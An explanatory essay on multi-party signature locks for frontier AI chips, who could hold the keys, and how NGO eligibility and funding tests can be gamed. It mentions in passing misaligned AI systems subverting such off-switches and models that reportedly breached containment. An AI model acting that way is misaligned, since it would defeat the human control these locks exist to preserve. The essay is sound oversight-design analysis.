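# Which NGOs could hold keys to frontier AI compute: eligibility criteria and how they are gamed

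## What a keyholder seat is and why an NGO might hold one

Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on frontier AI compute, which consists of clusters of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Several researchers and technologists have proposed fitting these clusters with a lock that opens only when a number of separate parties sign a digital permit. A keyholder seat is the right to give or withhold one of those signatures. Most of the proposals put regulators or states in the seats, but some leave room for a body outside both government and the AI industry. A natural candidate is a non-governmental organisation (NGO), which private individuals set up and run for a purpose other than profit.

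### Why chips can carry a lock

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing AI through hardware because chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. A government can detect a big training run because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. An owner can keep other people off a machine, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a few firms dominate the supply chain for the relevant chips. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59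 manufacturers.

Controls on frontier compute would not affect ordinary users, because training at that scale is too expensive for them. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough cloud computing for a run of 10^26 operations, the size singled out by a 2023 US executive order, would cost at least $100 million. They also concede that the controls will weaken over time. Better algorithms and cheaper chips let smaller machines reach a given level of ability every year, and a developer who learned to spread training over several sites would be harder to detect. They argue that the newest systems will still need the largest clusters as long as increasing scale improves results. That is plausible, but it means that locking clusters would control frontier systems and little else.

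### How a signature scheme works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most concrete account of such a lock, though it is a design on paper and not a product. The chip powers up with a usage allowance of zero, and then:

1. A small circuit on the chip, which Petrie calls a security block, generates a random number that it will not use again (a nonce). It sends the number, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
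2. The authoriser decides. If the answer is yes, the authoriser signs that particular number with a private key, and the signed result is the licence.
3. The security block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no secret worth having.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance. Each operation uses some of it up, and at zero the block halts whatever piece of the chip's logic it controls, such as addition or the routing of data.

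Without the random number, an owner could save one licence and reuse it for ever. A chip in a shielded building with no internet connection would never receive an order to stop, so Petrie has it stop by default unless permission keeps arriving. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of a chip like Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

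The design so far has one authoriser, whose private key could be stolen. Petrie's remedy is a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate before the key works. In general, at least m of n keyholders must sign, which is called an m-of-n threshold. Switching on a cluster improperly then requires control of m keyholders, while shutting it down requires control of n − m + 1, because that many refusals leave too few signatures. If all three of three keyholders must sign, these numbers are three and one; if two of three must sign, they are two and two. The safety of either arrangement depends on the odds of losing each keyholder and on the rule for vacant seats.

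In such a scheme, not responding has the same effect as refusing. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chips stop if police have sealed one keyholder's office or its only trained signatory is in hospital.

### Two versions of the idea

Sastry and colleagues call their version speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it. To prevent a risky training run from starting, the chips would begin a job only once all the parties had signed that job. The parties could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a device that keeps a nuclear weapon locked until several authorised people act together.

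The other version comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) prefers to regulate AI through legal liability and proposes hardware controls only if something stronger proves necessary. Industrial AI chips would then contain a trusted component that lets them keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military affiliation, all provide signatures every week. The purpose is to make it possible to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

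These jobs are quite different. Somebody who signs individual training runs has to understand them, which takes technical staff and access to details that companies guard closely. To address this, Sastry and colleagues suggest research into cryptographic proofs that would confirm a claim about a run without revealing other details. Buterin's signers need to know much less. They sign routinely every week, and the only real decision they may ever face is whether the world has reached the point at which everything should stop.

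In Buterin's scheme, one signature serves every device, so a signer cannot stop one company or spare another. Buterin chose this because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any ordinary safety law to exempt the army of the government that passes it. Each of Petrie's licences is made for one block's random number, which would allow an authoriser to renew some chips and let others lapse. An NGO that can make exceptions will be asked for them, and some of the people asking will have the power to close it down.

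### The case for an NGO, and the missing test

Neither text names an NGO. An independent auditor may be a commercial firm, and a civilian agency of the United Nations would satisfy Buterin's wording. The case for an NGO is that the other candidates may have conflicting interests. A regulator answers to a government that may want its own clusters to run, and an AI company makes money by running clusters. An international body usually consists of states that appoint its leaders and fund it. An NGO that depends on none of these could refuse to sign when the others found it convenient to agree. An NGO that always signed when its government did would add no protection.

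Sastry and colleagues also make a serious argument against multiparty control. It can spread power, but it can also give enormous power to each party with a veto, and some well-meant veto systems have blocked the very goals they served. An NGO has no electorate to remove it if it refuses for bad reasons. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) doubts outside referees in general. It describes finding or creating a third party that all the major powers would trust as "extremely difficult", and proposes using tamper-proof hardware as the referee instead. This mostly moves the problem, since somebody still has to write the rules that the hardware enforces. The paper allows for that to be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

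The engineering of the lock has had far more attention than the choice of keyholders, and it is still unclear how anyone would establish that a keyholder is independent. Buterin asks for a signer that is not "military-affiliated" but does not discuss whether a university with defence contracts or a charity chaired by a retired general would qualify, or who would decide. Sastry and colleagues want keyholders with an incentive to assess risk accurately, but leave the institutional side to be explored. Petrie puts the question of who authorises outside the scope of the design and mentions domestic regulators and treaty states as options.

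### How far the hardware has got

In a study for ARIA, a British government research funder, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second chip that sees everything going in and out and can block work that breaks its rules. The rules could require an unexpired licence for computations above a certain size, or the approval of several states for a large new training run. The processor could also stop the chip from operating unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months or so. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Several technical problems remain, including how to build an enclosure that can withstand attack by a determined state.

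Companies have deployed something much simpler. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has a tool named Fleet Intelligence that verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, but does not require anyone's signature before they run. By the end of November 2026, it covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and Nvidia was about to make it compulsory for some cloud providers outside the United States, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

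The usual objection to going further is that a licence lock is a kill switch. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The description is fair, since Petrie's own term is "off-switch". The worry is that whoever steals or subverts the mechanism could disable computers that many people depend on, and Sastry and colleagues include misaligned AI systems among those who might do so. Sharing keys reduces this risk, because a thief would need several of them, but does less to protect against their loss. Petrie points out that chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every authorisation key, and recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions.

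American legislators have so far avoided requiring a kill switch in AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill against AI chip smuggling, would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor inventories. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who later co-sponsored the Act, had originally planned to stop unlicensed chips from booting up as well. In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected to a version that would have had officials assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, including a kill switch.

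Supporters of the Act reply by citing a clause in its text. As quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, the clause bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch". The group interprets this as a prohibition, but on its face the clause only means that the Act does not itself require a kill switch. A manufacturer could still build one, and a later Congress could still require one. The Act's duties are mild in other ways too. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, quotes a House committee text of March 2026 under which periodic on-site audits would be enough to count as a "chip security mechanism".

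In early December 2026 the Act cleared its last committee hurdle on the way into the annual defence bill with minimal changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had yet to pass that bill. Foster wants to go further. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he intends to propose a rule in 2027 requiring each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would be the first half of a signature scheme. His plan as reported lacks the other half, which is to have several keyholders in place of one government office.

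Other American proposals also give the power to few people, or give outsiders a different role. The AI Kill Switch Act, still in committee in November 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems after consulting other officials, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, not yet a bill, would give a public-interest advocate a seat on the board of each AI company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The advocate would have one vote among the directors and no key to the chips.

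As far as public reporting shows, no AI cluster requires an outsider's signature, and no NGO holds such a key. Evidence about which organisations could be trusted with one has to come by analogy from institutions that already vet NGOs for other purposes and from systems that already give keys to outsiders, such as the volunteers who help guard the internet's root key.

### GONGOs, and two ways to choose wrongly

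Whether an organisation is an NGO depends on who founds and runs it, and its legal form is poor evidence of that. A government-organised NGO (GONGO) is formally private, but a state has set it up, staffs it or directs it. Its statutes and registration can look just like those of an organisation that citizens founded on their own. Companies can create similar organisations.

Capture is a broader concept than the government-organised NGO (GONGO). A keyholder is captured when it signs or refuses as some outside party wishes. This can happen to an organisation with honest founders, for example after a threat to its largest grant or a call from a prosecutor. Checking an NGO's origins would catch many GONGOs but miss these cases.

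Any procedure for vetting candidates can therefore err by admitting a captured body or by excluding an independent one. The first error is hard to notice because a captured keyholder signs every week like the rest and gives itself away only by signing when it should have refused. If another keyholder controls it, a 3-of-3 rule requires only two separate decisions, and under a 2-of-3 rule the two of them can switch on any cluster without the third. If an outsider controls it, a 3-of-3 rule gives that outsider a veto over every chip in the scheme.

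The damage from excluding an independent body is harder to notice, because the seat goes to the next candidate. These mistakes are unlikely to be random, and the organisations that have shown they can refuse are the most exposed to them. An NGO that has annoyed a powerful government is more likely than a docile one to have a court case against it, a frozen bank account or an official label as somebody's agent, and each of these looks like a sound reason for rejection on a vetting form.

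A stricter test does not both admit fewer government-organized NGOs (GONGOs) and exclude fewer independent ones. A ban on all government money would shut out many GONGOs, but also every independent charity that accepts a public grant. A rule that defers to the courts of the NGO's home state, where it is registered and its staff face prosecution, would save the vetters a lot of work but let that state choose which of its critics may hold a key.

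## The written criteria that existing bodies use

Three institutions have written rules for admitting outsiders to smaller roles than holding keys to frontier AI compute. The United Nations lets NGOs speak at its meetings, the operator of the internet's root key lets volunteers help unlock it, and the European Union takes advice on AI from independent experts and interest groups.

### What the three bodies let outsiders do

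The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), whose members are states, grants NGOs consultative status. This accreditation lets them attend and speak at many UN meetings and submit written statements, but gives them no part in decisions. ECOSOC set out the rules in *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), better known as Resolution 1996/31, which it adopted without a vote.

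The internet's Domain Name System turns website names into numerical addresses. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can check the answers, and trust in those signatures depends on one root key, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* describes two roles for outsiders. Fourteen cryptographic officers attend ceremonies once or twice a year, help activate the device that stores the key, and attest that the operator ran the ceremony properly. Seven recovery key share holders keep smart cards that decrypt a backup in a disaster. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 active representatives from 17 countries, and four of the representatives have served since 2010.

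The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, created two advisory bodies. The scientific panel has 60 experts who help the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit, police general-purpose AI models. The advisory forum has 174 members from industry, universities and civil society. The Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

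The panel has stronger powers than the forum. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of members can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and a third of them can ask the Office to demand information from a company, though the Office may refuse. By its meeting of 23 November 2026, the panel had contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The forum met a week earlier to adopt its rules of procedure and elect two co-chairs.

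The clauses in these three sets of rules fall into six groups.

| | ECOSOC (NGOs) | IANA (individuals) | European Commission (panel and forum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Headquarters, executive officer, democratically adopted constitution | None | Panel members serve in person and may not delegate |
| Origin | No government or treaty as founder | None | None |
| Money | Mainly from members; state support declared | No pay; travel costs covered | Panel members declare grants and larger shareholdings |
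| People | State-designated members may not impede free expression | Nobody from the organisations that run the root zone | Panel members may not work for or contract with an AI provider |
| Competence | Recognised standing in the field, or else representative character | Integrity and judgement first, technical knowledge second | Doctorate or equivalent for the panel; recognised AI expertise for the forum |
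| Representativeness | Accountable to members; large membership for the top grade | Diversity across the whole group | Nationality quotas for the panel; balance of interests for the forum |

### Legal form and origin

Under the UN resolution, an NGO must have a headquarters, an executive officer and a democratically adopted constitution. A conference or other representative body must set its policy, and its executive must answer to that body. These clauses work against letterhead organisations, in which one person claims to speak for thousands. They also give members some control over a director who acts against their wishes. For a keyholder seat, they would also settle who inside the organisation may authorise a signature. Under the EU's panel rules, by contrast, experts serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their work, which prevents an employer from substituting a colleague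 it prefers.

These requirements are all easy to meet. Suppose forty engineers who work for the same AI company start an association for responsible computing. They vote on a constitution, hold a yearly conference, elect an officer and rent a room. The association meets every formal requirement, but the company can still fire any member who votes to withhold a signature.

The UN counts any organisation "not established by a governmental entity or intergovernmental agreement" as non-governmental. This prevents a ministry from founding an organisation to give itself a second voice at the UN. However, the clause covers only how an organisation was founded, and the resolution expressly allows governments to designate members, as long as those members do not interfere with the free expression of the organisation's views.

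A draft decision before ECOSOC (1996) proposed granting general consultative status, the highest grade, to the Asian Forum of Parliamentarians on Population and Development. Its name suggests that its members are serving legislators. Being legislators doesn't stop them from advising the UN on population, and they can found such a forum without any government signing its founding document. But if the forum held a key to AI clusters, its members would also vote at home on the laws and budgets that govern those clusters, under party discipline.

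### Money

Under the resolution, an NGO's basic resources should come mainly from its affiliates, other components or individual members. This is presumably because whoever funds an organisation controls it, so the members should fund it. An applicant funded mainly from other sources must explain why "to the satisfaction of the Committee", which means to the states on the UN's Committee on NGOs. Applicants must also disclose the donors and amounts of voluntary contributions and declare any direct or indirect government support, which must be used for purposes in line with the UN's aims.

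The clause sets no ceiling on government funding, so an NGO with nine-tenths of its income from one ministry could qualify if it declared the money and the Committee accepted its explanation. The clause therefore discourages hidden dependence but does little about declared dependence, which cannot be judged without figures.

The same draft decision also listed the Union of Arab Banks. A bankers' union can easily live on subscriptions because its members are businesses with a common interest to promote. The equivalent for a keyholder seat would be an association of data-centre operators. It could be wholly member-funded, democratically run and free of state money, yet every member would lose revenue whenever the association withheld a signature. A gatekeeper who copied the clause unchanged would admit that association more readily than a research charity that has no members and lives on grants.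 Funding from members shows independence from outsiders, which is of little use when the members themselves have the conflict of interest. The World Health Organization has a separate rule on company influence for such cases.

IANA's representatives serve without pay. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* offers airfare, accommodation and a stipend for incidental costs, so a volunteer has no salary to lose by falling out with the operator. But apart from the ban on three named organisations, IANA's criteria don't restrict where volunteers earn their living. Unpaid service also favours people whose employers give them time off, and those employers could withdraw it.

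Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the EU pays its panel only for tasks that the AI Office requests. Members may also prepare alerts on their own initiative, but the regulation's wording suggests that this work is unpaid. Perhaps unintentionally, this rewards members for answering the Office's questions over raising new ones. The problem would be much worse for a keyholder whose fee depended on signing.

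### People

The EU has the most detailed rules about individuals. Under the regulation, an expert must not be employed by an AI provider or in a contractual relationship with one during the term of office, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". This clause could be a reason for the ban or a limit on it. If it is a limit, experts may hold contracts that could not affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) omitted the clause and applied the ban from the moment of application. Someone who resigned from an AI company the day before applying would still have complied.

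A declaration form covers other interests. Applicants list jobs, advisory posts, research support and expert testimony from the past five years, current investments of more than €10,000 or 5 per cent of the votes in a relevant company, intellectual property, and the interests of spouses, children and parents. Declaring an interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Commission officials decide whether a real conflict exists, and if so they may reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as missing certain meetings. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints, so outsiders can check its judgement about them but not about the applicants it rejected.

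Critics disagree about whether this can work. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that conflicts of interest on the panel are impossible to manage because AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence enforcers indirectly. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, published in Tech Policy Press, counters that the best people in AI often have some tie to industry, such as a research grant, and that this need not matter if enough members have no ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

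The second argument has some force for sixty people who decide by majority, since the others can outvote a few compromised members. It does not apply to a keyholder seat, where nobody can outvote the single signatory, unless the NGO's own board votes on every decision.

Suppose a think tank depends on a single large gift from an AI company and would close if the company stopped giving. The gift goes to the institution, and no member of staff has a job or a contract with the company, so they would all pass the EU's fixed rule. They would have to declare the gift as research support, but an official might well conclude that it did not influence them.

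The EU's rule requires the experts to be independent from AI providers but from nobody else. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that Professor Alessandro Abate of Oxford had become Lead Scientific Adviser as the AI Office began enforcing the Act, and the European Commission's list of panel members includes an Alessandro Abate. This is neither hidden nor improper, because the panel exists to help the Commission, but it would be a problem if a keyholder worked for the gatekeeper.

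IANA's ban covers the organisations that run the system the outsiders watch. These are ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names; PTI, its affiliate, which performs the IANA work; and Verisign, the company that helps manage the root zone. The ban is a good starting point for a keyholder rule, which could bar anyone from the cluster operators, the chipmaker or the other keyholders. But a list of named organisations can go out of date. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) also excluded people affiliated with the US Department of Commerce. The current criteria no longer mention the department, and they don't exclude civil servants of any country.

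IANA also chooses the representatives itself, although they are outsiders meant to give the internet's technical community confidence in IANA as the operator. It reviews applications when a post falls vacant, keeps the candidates and its discussions confidential, and publishes the name and country of whoever it selects. IANA may not have abused this power, but the community can check only whether the people chosen meet the criteria, because it never sees who was passed over.

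### Competence

The UN resolution requires an organisation to have "recognized standing" in its field, which excludes groups that nobody in the field has heard of and puts newcomers at a disadvantage, whatever their quality. The EU's panel required a doctorate or equivalent experience, "proven scientific impact", and expertise in at least one of eight areas. One of these was measuring computing power, including ways to verify what companies report, which is close to what a signer of training runs would need. For the forum, the European Commission's *Article 67* requires only recognised expertise in AI.

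IANA, by contrast, says strong technical knowledge is "not the primary factor" and accepts candidates who don't yet know the system if they are committed to learning it. Its list of criteria begins with integrity and sound judgement. The duties are mostly about being available, which includes attending ceremonies, answering staff promptly and keeping travel documents current. Representatives must also look after the materials safely. Candidates undergo a background check.

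The right model depends on what the keyholder signs. The EU's kind of expertise suits a keyholder who signs individual training runs, while IANA's priorities are a better fit for Buterin's weekly permit. The weekly signer still has to recognise an emergency, but a small NGO could take advice on that.

A university institute with a dozen famous machine-learning researchers would easily pass a test of scientific impact. It could still stop a cluster by accident if the weekly signature fell due in August, when nobody was on duty, the signing device was in a desk drawer, and the one professor who knew the procedure was on a long flight.

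### Representativeness

The UN's resolution requires an NGO to have either recognised standing in its field or a representative character. The Council wants both expert advice and the views of organisations that "represent important elements of public opinion". Every applicant also needs some means of accountability to its members, who must control its policies through voting or another "democratic and transparent" process.

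General status is for organisations whose considerable membership broadly represents major parts of society in many countries. They may propose agenda items and submit statements of up to 2,000 words to the Council, compared with 500 for a specialist NGO, but they cannot vote.

Under the resolution, accredited organisations should also be representative as a group, together reflecting the major viewpoints and regions "in a balanced way". IANA likewise looks for diversity of geography, culture and experience across its representatives. The EU's panel has one to three nationals from each member state where suitable candidates exist, and at least four-fifths of its members must come from the EU and three associated countries.

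The AI Act requires its advisory forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 67 Advisory forum* (2024). The European Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a staff member on the forum, counts 36 members who represent registered non-profits, about a fifth. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) treats this as the share of seats that went to groups working for rights and the public interest. That is a crude measure, since a trade association can be a registered non-profit and a public university may not be one. The balance therefore depends a lot on how the person counting classifies members. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports an even split between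 the co-chairs, with one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe for the non-commercial side and one from a Portuguese data company for the commercial side.

Balancing the membership also took time, and the appointments came nine months after the call for members closed in September 2025. By April 2026, more than 35 organisations and researchers had complained to the AI Office about delay and limited transparency, in a letter that ECNL (2026) coordinated. An advisory forum can wait nine months, but a cluster that needed every keyholder's signature to run would be idle for most of a year.

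Membership numbers alone prove little. A federation of state-enterprise workers could have three million members in thirty countries, all enrolled automatically when hired, and a congress that approves a single list of officers every four years. It would have a considerable membership from major parts of society, a constitution and a vote, but its members would have had no choice about joining or about who leads it.

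### Must a keyholder have a mandate?

A common objection to giving an NGO this much power is that nobody elected it. Its board often appoints its own successors, and its money comes from donors, so it has to please them. When such a body can block what companies and governments want to do, private individuals make decisions that affect the public, and the public cannot vote them out.

The UN's rules mostly support this objection. The resolution draws a "fundamental" distinction between participation and consultation. States outside the Council may take part in its deliberations without a vote, while NGOs may only be consulted, so it matters less to the UN who elected them. A keyholder would have far more power than any NGO with consultative status, so UN accreditation cannot serve as proof of a right to hold a key.

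A keyholder does not need an electoral mandate, because it can only refuse. It cannot write the rules, spend public money or start a training run on its own. People who make choices on behalf of others need a mandate, but a keyholder is useful only if it is independent, and elections would not make it so. Governments already have an electoral mandate, and they or their regulators would hold other seats. Another keyholder answering to the same voters would tend to reach the same decisions.

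The EU's two bodies offer modest support for this. The panel, which can raise a formal alert about a company's model, has a strict independence rule and excludes representatives of interests. The forum, which gives general advice, has a balanced membership that includes companies. Lawmakers preferred independence for the body whose work was closer to enforcement. But neither body can stop anything, and the decision stays with the Commission, which is at least indirectly accountable to voters. Since no outsider in any of the three systems can halt other people's work, the rest of the argument has to rely on analogy.

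Even on its own terms, the reply only explains why a keyholder might not need voters. It doesn't answer the objection for an NGO that obeys its donors, because such an NGO lacks the independence the reply depends on. Anyone who makes this defence has to show that the particular organisation could survive losing its largest funder.

### When refusal stops work that others need

Whether a keyholder "only" refuses depends on what happens by default. If an NGO that signs new training runs declines one, the company loses time and perhaps a good deal of money, but everything already running continues, so people who depend on existing services notice nothing. In this case, the claim that the NGO only refused holds up reasonably well, because it kept things as they were.

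Under a weekly permit the position reverses, because a refusal switches off machines that hospitals, banks and laboratories may be using. If all three of Buterin's signers must agree, the NGO alone could do this everywhere at once. The reply that the NGO is merely refusing fails here, because the refusal has the same effect as an order to shut down. A person who can give that order is governing, and the public may fairly ask who gave them the right.

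A keyholder who can stop work that others need can also ask for something in return for signing, such as a policy change unrelated to safety. Independence does not prevent this and may make it worse, because nobody has the leverage to restrain an independent body. The objection about elections is essentially a worry about this lack of restraint.

A popular mandate would still be a poor solution, because it is unclear who would vote. An NGO's members are a small, self-selected group, and most of the people affected by a shutdown live in countries where the NGO has no members. A test of mass membership, like the one for general status at the UN, would favour organisations that grew large for other reasons.

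It would be better to limit the power to what suits an unelected holder. Britain's unelected House of Lords can delay most bills but cannot stop them, and a single keyholder's refusal could work the same way. It might delay a run for a fixed period, on grounds set in advance and with public reasons, and lapse unless another keyholder joined in. A 2-of-3 rule has a similar effect.

A 2-of-3 rule makes an unelected NGO tolerable as a keyholder because the NGO can't block a decision alone, but it also lets the other two keyholders act without the NGO. A 3-of-3 rule gives every keyholder a veto, so it requires the most legitimacy. A scheme that signs individual runs can reasonably choose 3-of-3 with a time limit on refusals. A single NGO's veto is hard to justify for weekly permits that cover everything.

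Under IANA's rules, an officer who cannot attend at least one ceremony a year may lose the post at the operator's discretion. One who resigns must carry on until a replacement is ready, and the current list has twelve backups. These rules help keep the service running and make the representatives good witnesses, but they would work badly for keyholders who may need to refuse, because an absence in protest would look the same on paper as any other absence. A keyholder's rules would have to count a signed refusal, with reasons, as attendance.

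## Measuring dependence on funders, and the case of state money

No written rule at the UN, IANA or the European Commission sets a numerical test for whether an NGO could survive losing its largest funder. Whoever screens an NGO for a keyholder seat could start with three figures that an accountant can calculate from its accounts and grant agreements.

### Three measures

Let s be a funder's share of the NGO's yearly income, so a funder who gives $2 million of a $10 million income has s = 0.2.

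- The largest share is the biggest s on the list: L = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).
- The concentration of income is the sum of the squared shares: H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². A single funder gives H = 1, and ten equal funders give 0.1. Competition authorities use the same sum, which they call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to see how far a few firms dominate a market.
- The survival time is the number of months the NGO could go on paying its bills after its largest funder left: T = R ÷ (E − I + F). R is the money in reserve that the NGO may spend as it likes, E its monthly spending, I its monthly income before the loss, and F what the funder gave each month. If E − I + F is zero or less, the NGO can manage without that funder.

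Suppose one NGO gets 40 per cent of its income from a foundation and the rest from hundreds of members, while another gets 40 per cent from a foundation and 30 per cent from each of two companies. The largest share is the same, but the concentration (the sum of the squared shares) is about 0.16 for the first and 0.34 for the second. Neither measure accounts for savings. An NGO that gets 60 per cent of its income from one source but has three years' spending in the bank can more easily risk offending that source than one that gets 25 per cent and has two weeks' cash.

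Survival time is therefore the closest of these measures to financial dependence, meaning reliance on a funder whose withdrawal would close the organisation or force it to change its work. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because donors often restrict a grant to one project. An NGO can't use that money for rent or salaries elsewhere, so counting it as reserves makes the organisation look safer than it is.

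### A budget that passes

Take an NGO with an income of $10 million. A ministry gives 40 per cent, a foundation whose wealth is shares in an AI company gives 30 per cent, several other foundations together give 20 per cent, and members pay 10 per cent. For simplicity, count the other foundations as one funder and the members as another. Then:

- L = 0.40
- H = 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

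If the NGO spends everything it receives and has $2 million in free reserves, losing the ministry's $4 million a year would use up those reserves in six months.

This NGO would easily pass a rule that no funder may supply more than 50 per cent of an NGO's money, yet 70 per cent of its funding comes from two parties with a stake in compute. The ministry belongs to a government that may want to keep its own clusters running, and the foundation loses money if the AI company's shares fall. Treating them as one funder gives a largest share of 0.70, a concentration of 0.54 and a survival time of about three and a half months.

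Whether to count the ministry and the foundation as one funder is a matter of judgement. A ministry in a country with no frontier clusters might welcome a halt to foreign ones, in which case it would press the NGO not to sign while the foundation pressed it to sign. Counting them together would then overstate the pressure to sign, though either could still do the NGO serious damage by withdrawing its funding.

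### Splitting a grant

All three figures depend on who counts as a separate funder, so an NGO or its backers can improve them without changing where the money comes from. Suppose the ministry stops paying the NGO directly and sends $1 million through each of four intermediaries, such as a research council, a development agency and two friendly charities. Splitting a share s into k equal parts turns s² into s²/k, so the ministry's contribution to the concentration falls from 0.16 to 0.04. The AI-linked foundation could do the same through three intermediaries of its own.

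| | Direct grants | Ministry's grant split in four | Foundation's grant also split in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share on paper | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Concentration on paper | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Survival time on paper | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Money from the ministry and the AI-linked foundation | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Survival time if the ministry stops paying | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

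One ministry official can cancel four of the NGO's grants in an afternoon, even though the last column shows it with a broad base of support and a year's safety on paper.

The obvious remedy is to count all the money that a single person or office could stop as coming from one funder. A pooled fund with many donors and a board that picks its own grantees would still count separately, as it should, because it might well keep paying after the ministry left. But the gatekeeper has to see the intermediaries' books, and some will refuse to show them. It could then attribute money of unknown origin to the largest known funder. That would catch most splitting, but it would also penalise NGOs whose donors stay anonymous to avoid punishment by their own government.

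### Does state money silence NGOs?

We have assumed so far that a large funder can expect obedience. For decades, researchers have tested a narrower claim, that NGOs become politically quieter when they take government money. Most of the evidence suggests they don't.

*Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) gives reasons to expect either answer. An NGO may avoid criticising whoever pays it, or become so busy with grant applications and reporting that it has no time for politics. But a funded NGO also has a reason to lobby, to protect its budget. Governments also come to need the NGOs that run services for them, which makes it harder to retaliate. These effects could cancel out, so the question is empirical.

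The evidence came from two American samples. One was a 1998 survey of 1,236 religious congregations. About 3 per cent of congregations nationally received government money for social services. Among the funded ones, 59 per cent had engaged in at least one of eight political activities, such as registering voters or lobbying, against 41 per cent of the rest. After controls for size, theology, location and general involvement in the community, funded congregations were more likely to engage in each of the eight activities, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Their odds of organising a demonstration or march were about three and a half times as high.

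The other sample followed non-profits in Minneapolis–St Paul from 1980 to 1994, starting with 229. Between 1980 and 1984, 35 per cent of those with public money lobbied, compared with 13 per cent of those without. With controls, three of twelve tests showed a positive effect of funding on later lobbying, and the other nine showed no significant effect.

These results are less reassuring for a keyholder than they look. Only seven congregations got more than a tenth of their income from government, and none got more than 27 per cent, so the sample shows very little about heavy dependence. The Minneapolis sample is better, since 15 to 20 per cent of its organisations relied on government for over two-thirds of their income. But only 156 organisations remained in the study by 1994, and small and new ones were the most likely to have dropped out. A group that lost its grant and closed would not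 appear in the later answers.

Data from the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby EU institutions report their finances, suggest the opposite. A statistical model of NGOs on the register predicts that lobbying falls from 36.4 to 26.7 per cent of the budget as the public share of income rises from zero to 100 per cent. For money from national governments, the predicted fall is from 35 to 23.3 per cent, while EU money makes no significant difference. Two-thirds of the 781 NGOs with public funding still reported some lobbying, so the effect is to reduce lobbying, not to end it.

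The register covers only attempts to influence the EU, and an NGO that depends on its own government's money may lobby at home instead. The figures are also self-reported and can't establish cause. NGOs that got more than half their income from government did not behave significantly differently from the others, so this data gives no reason to set a cap at 50 per cent. Some earlier research, however, had found less advocacy above that level.

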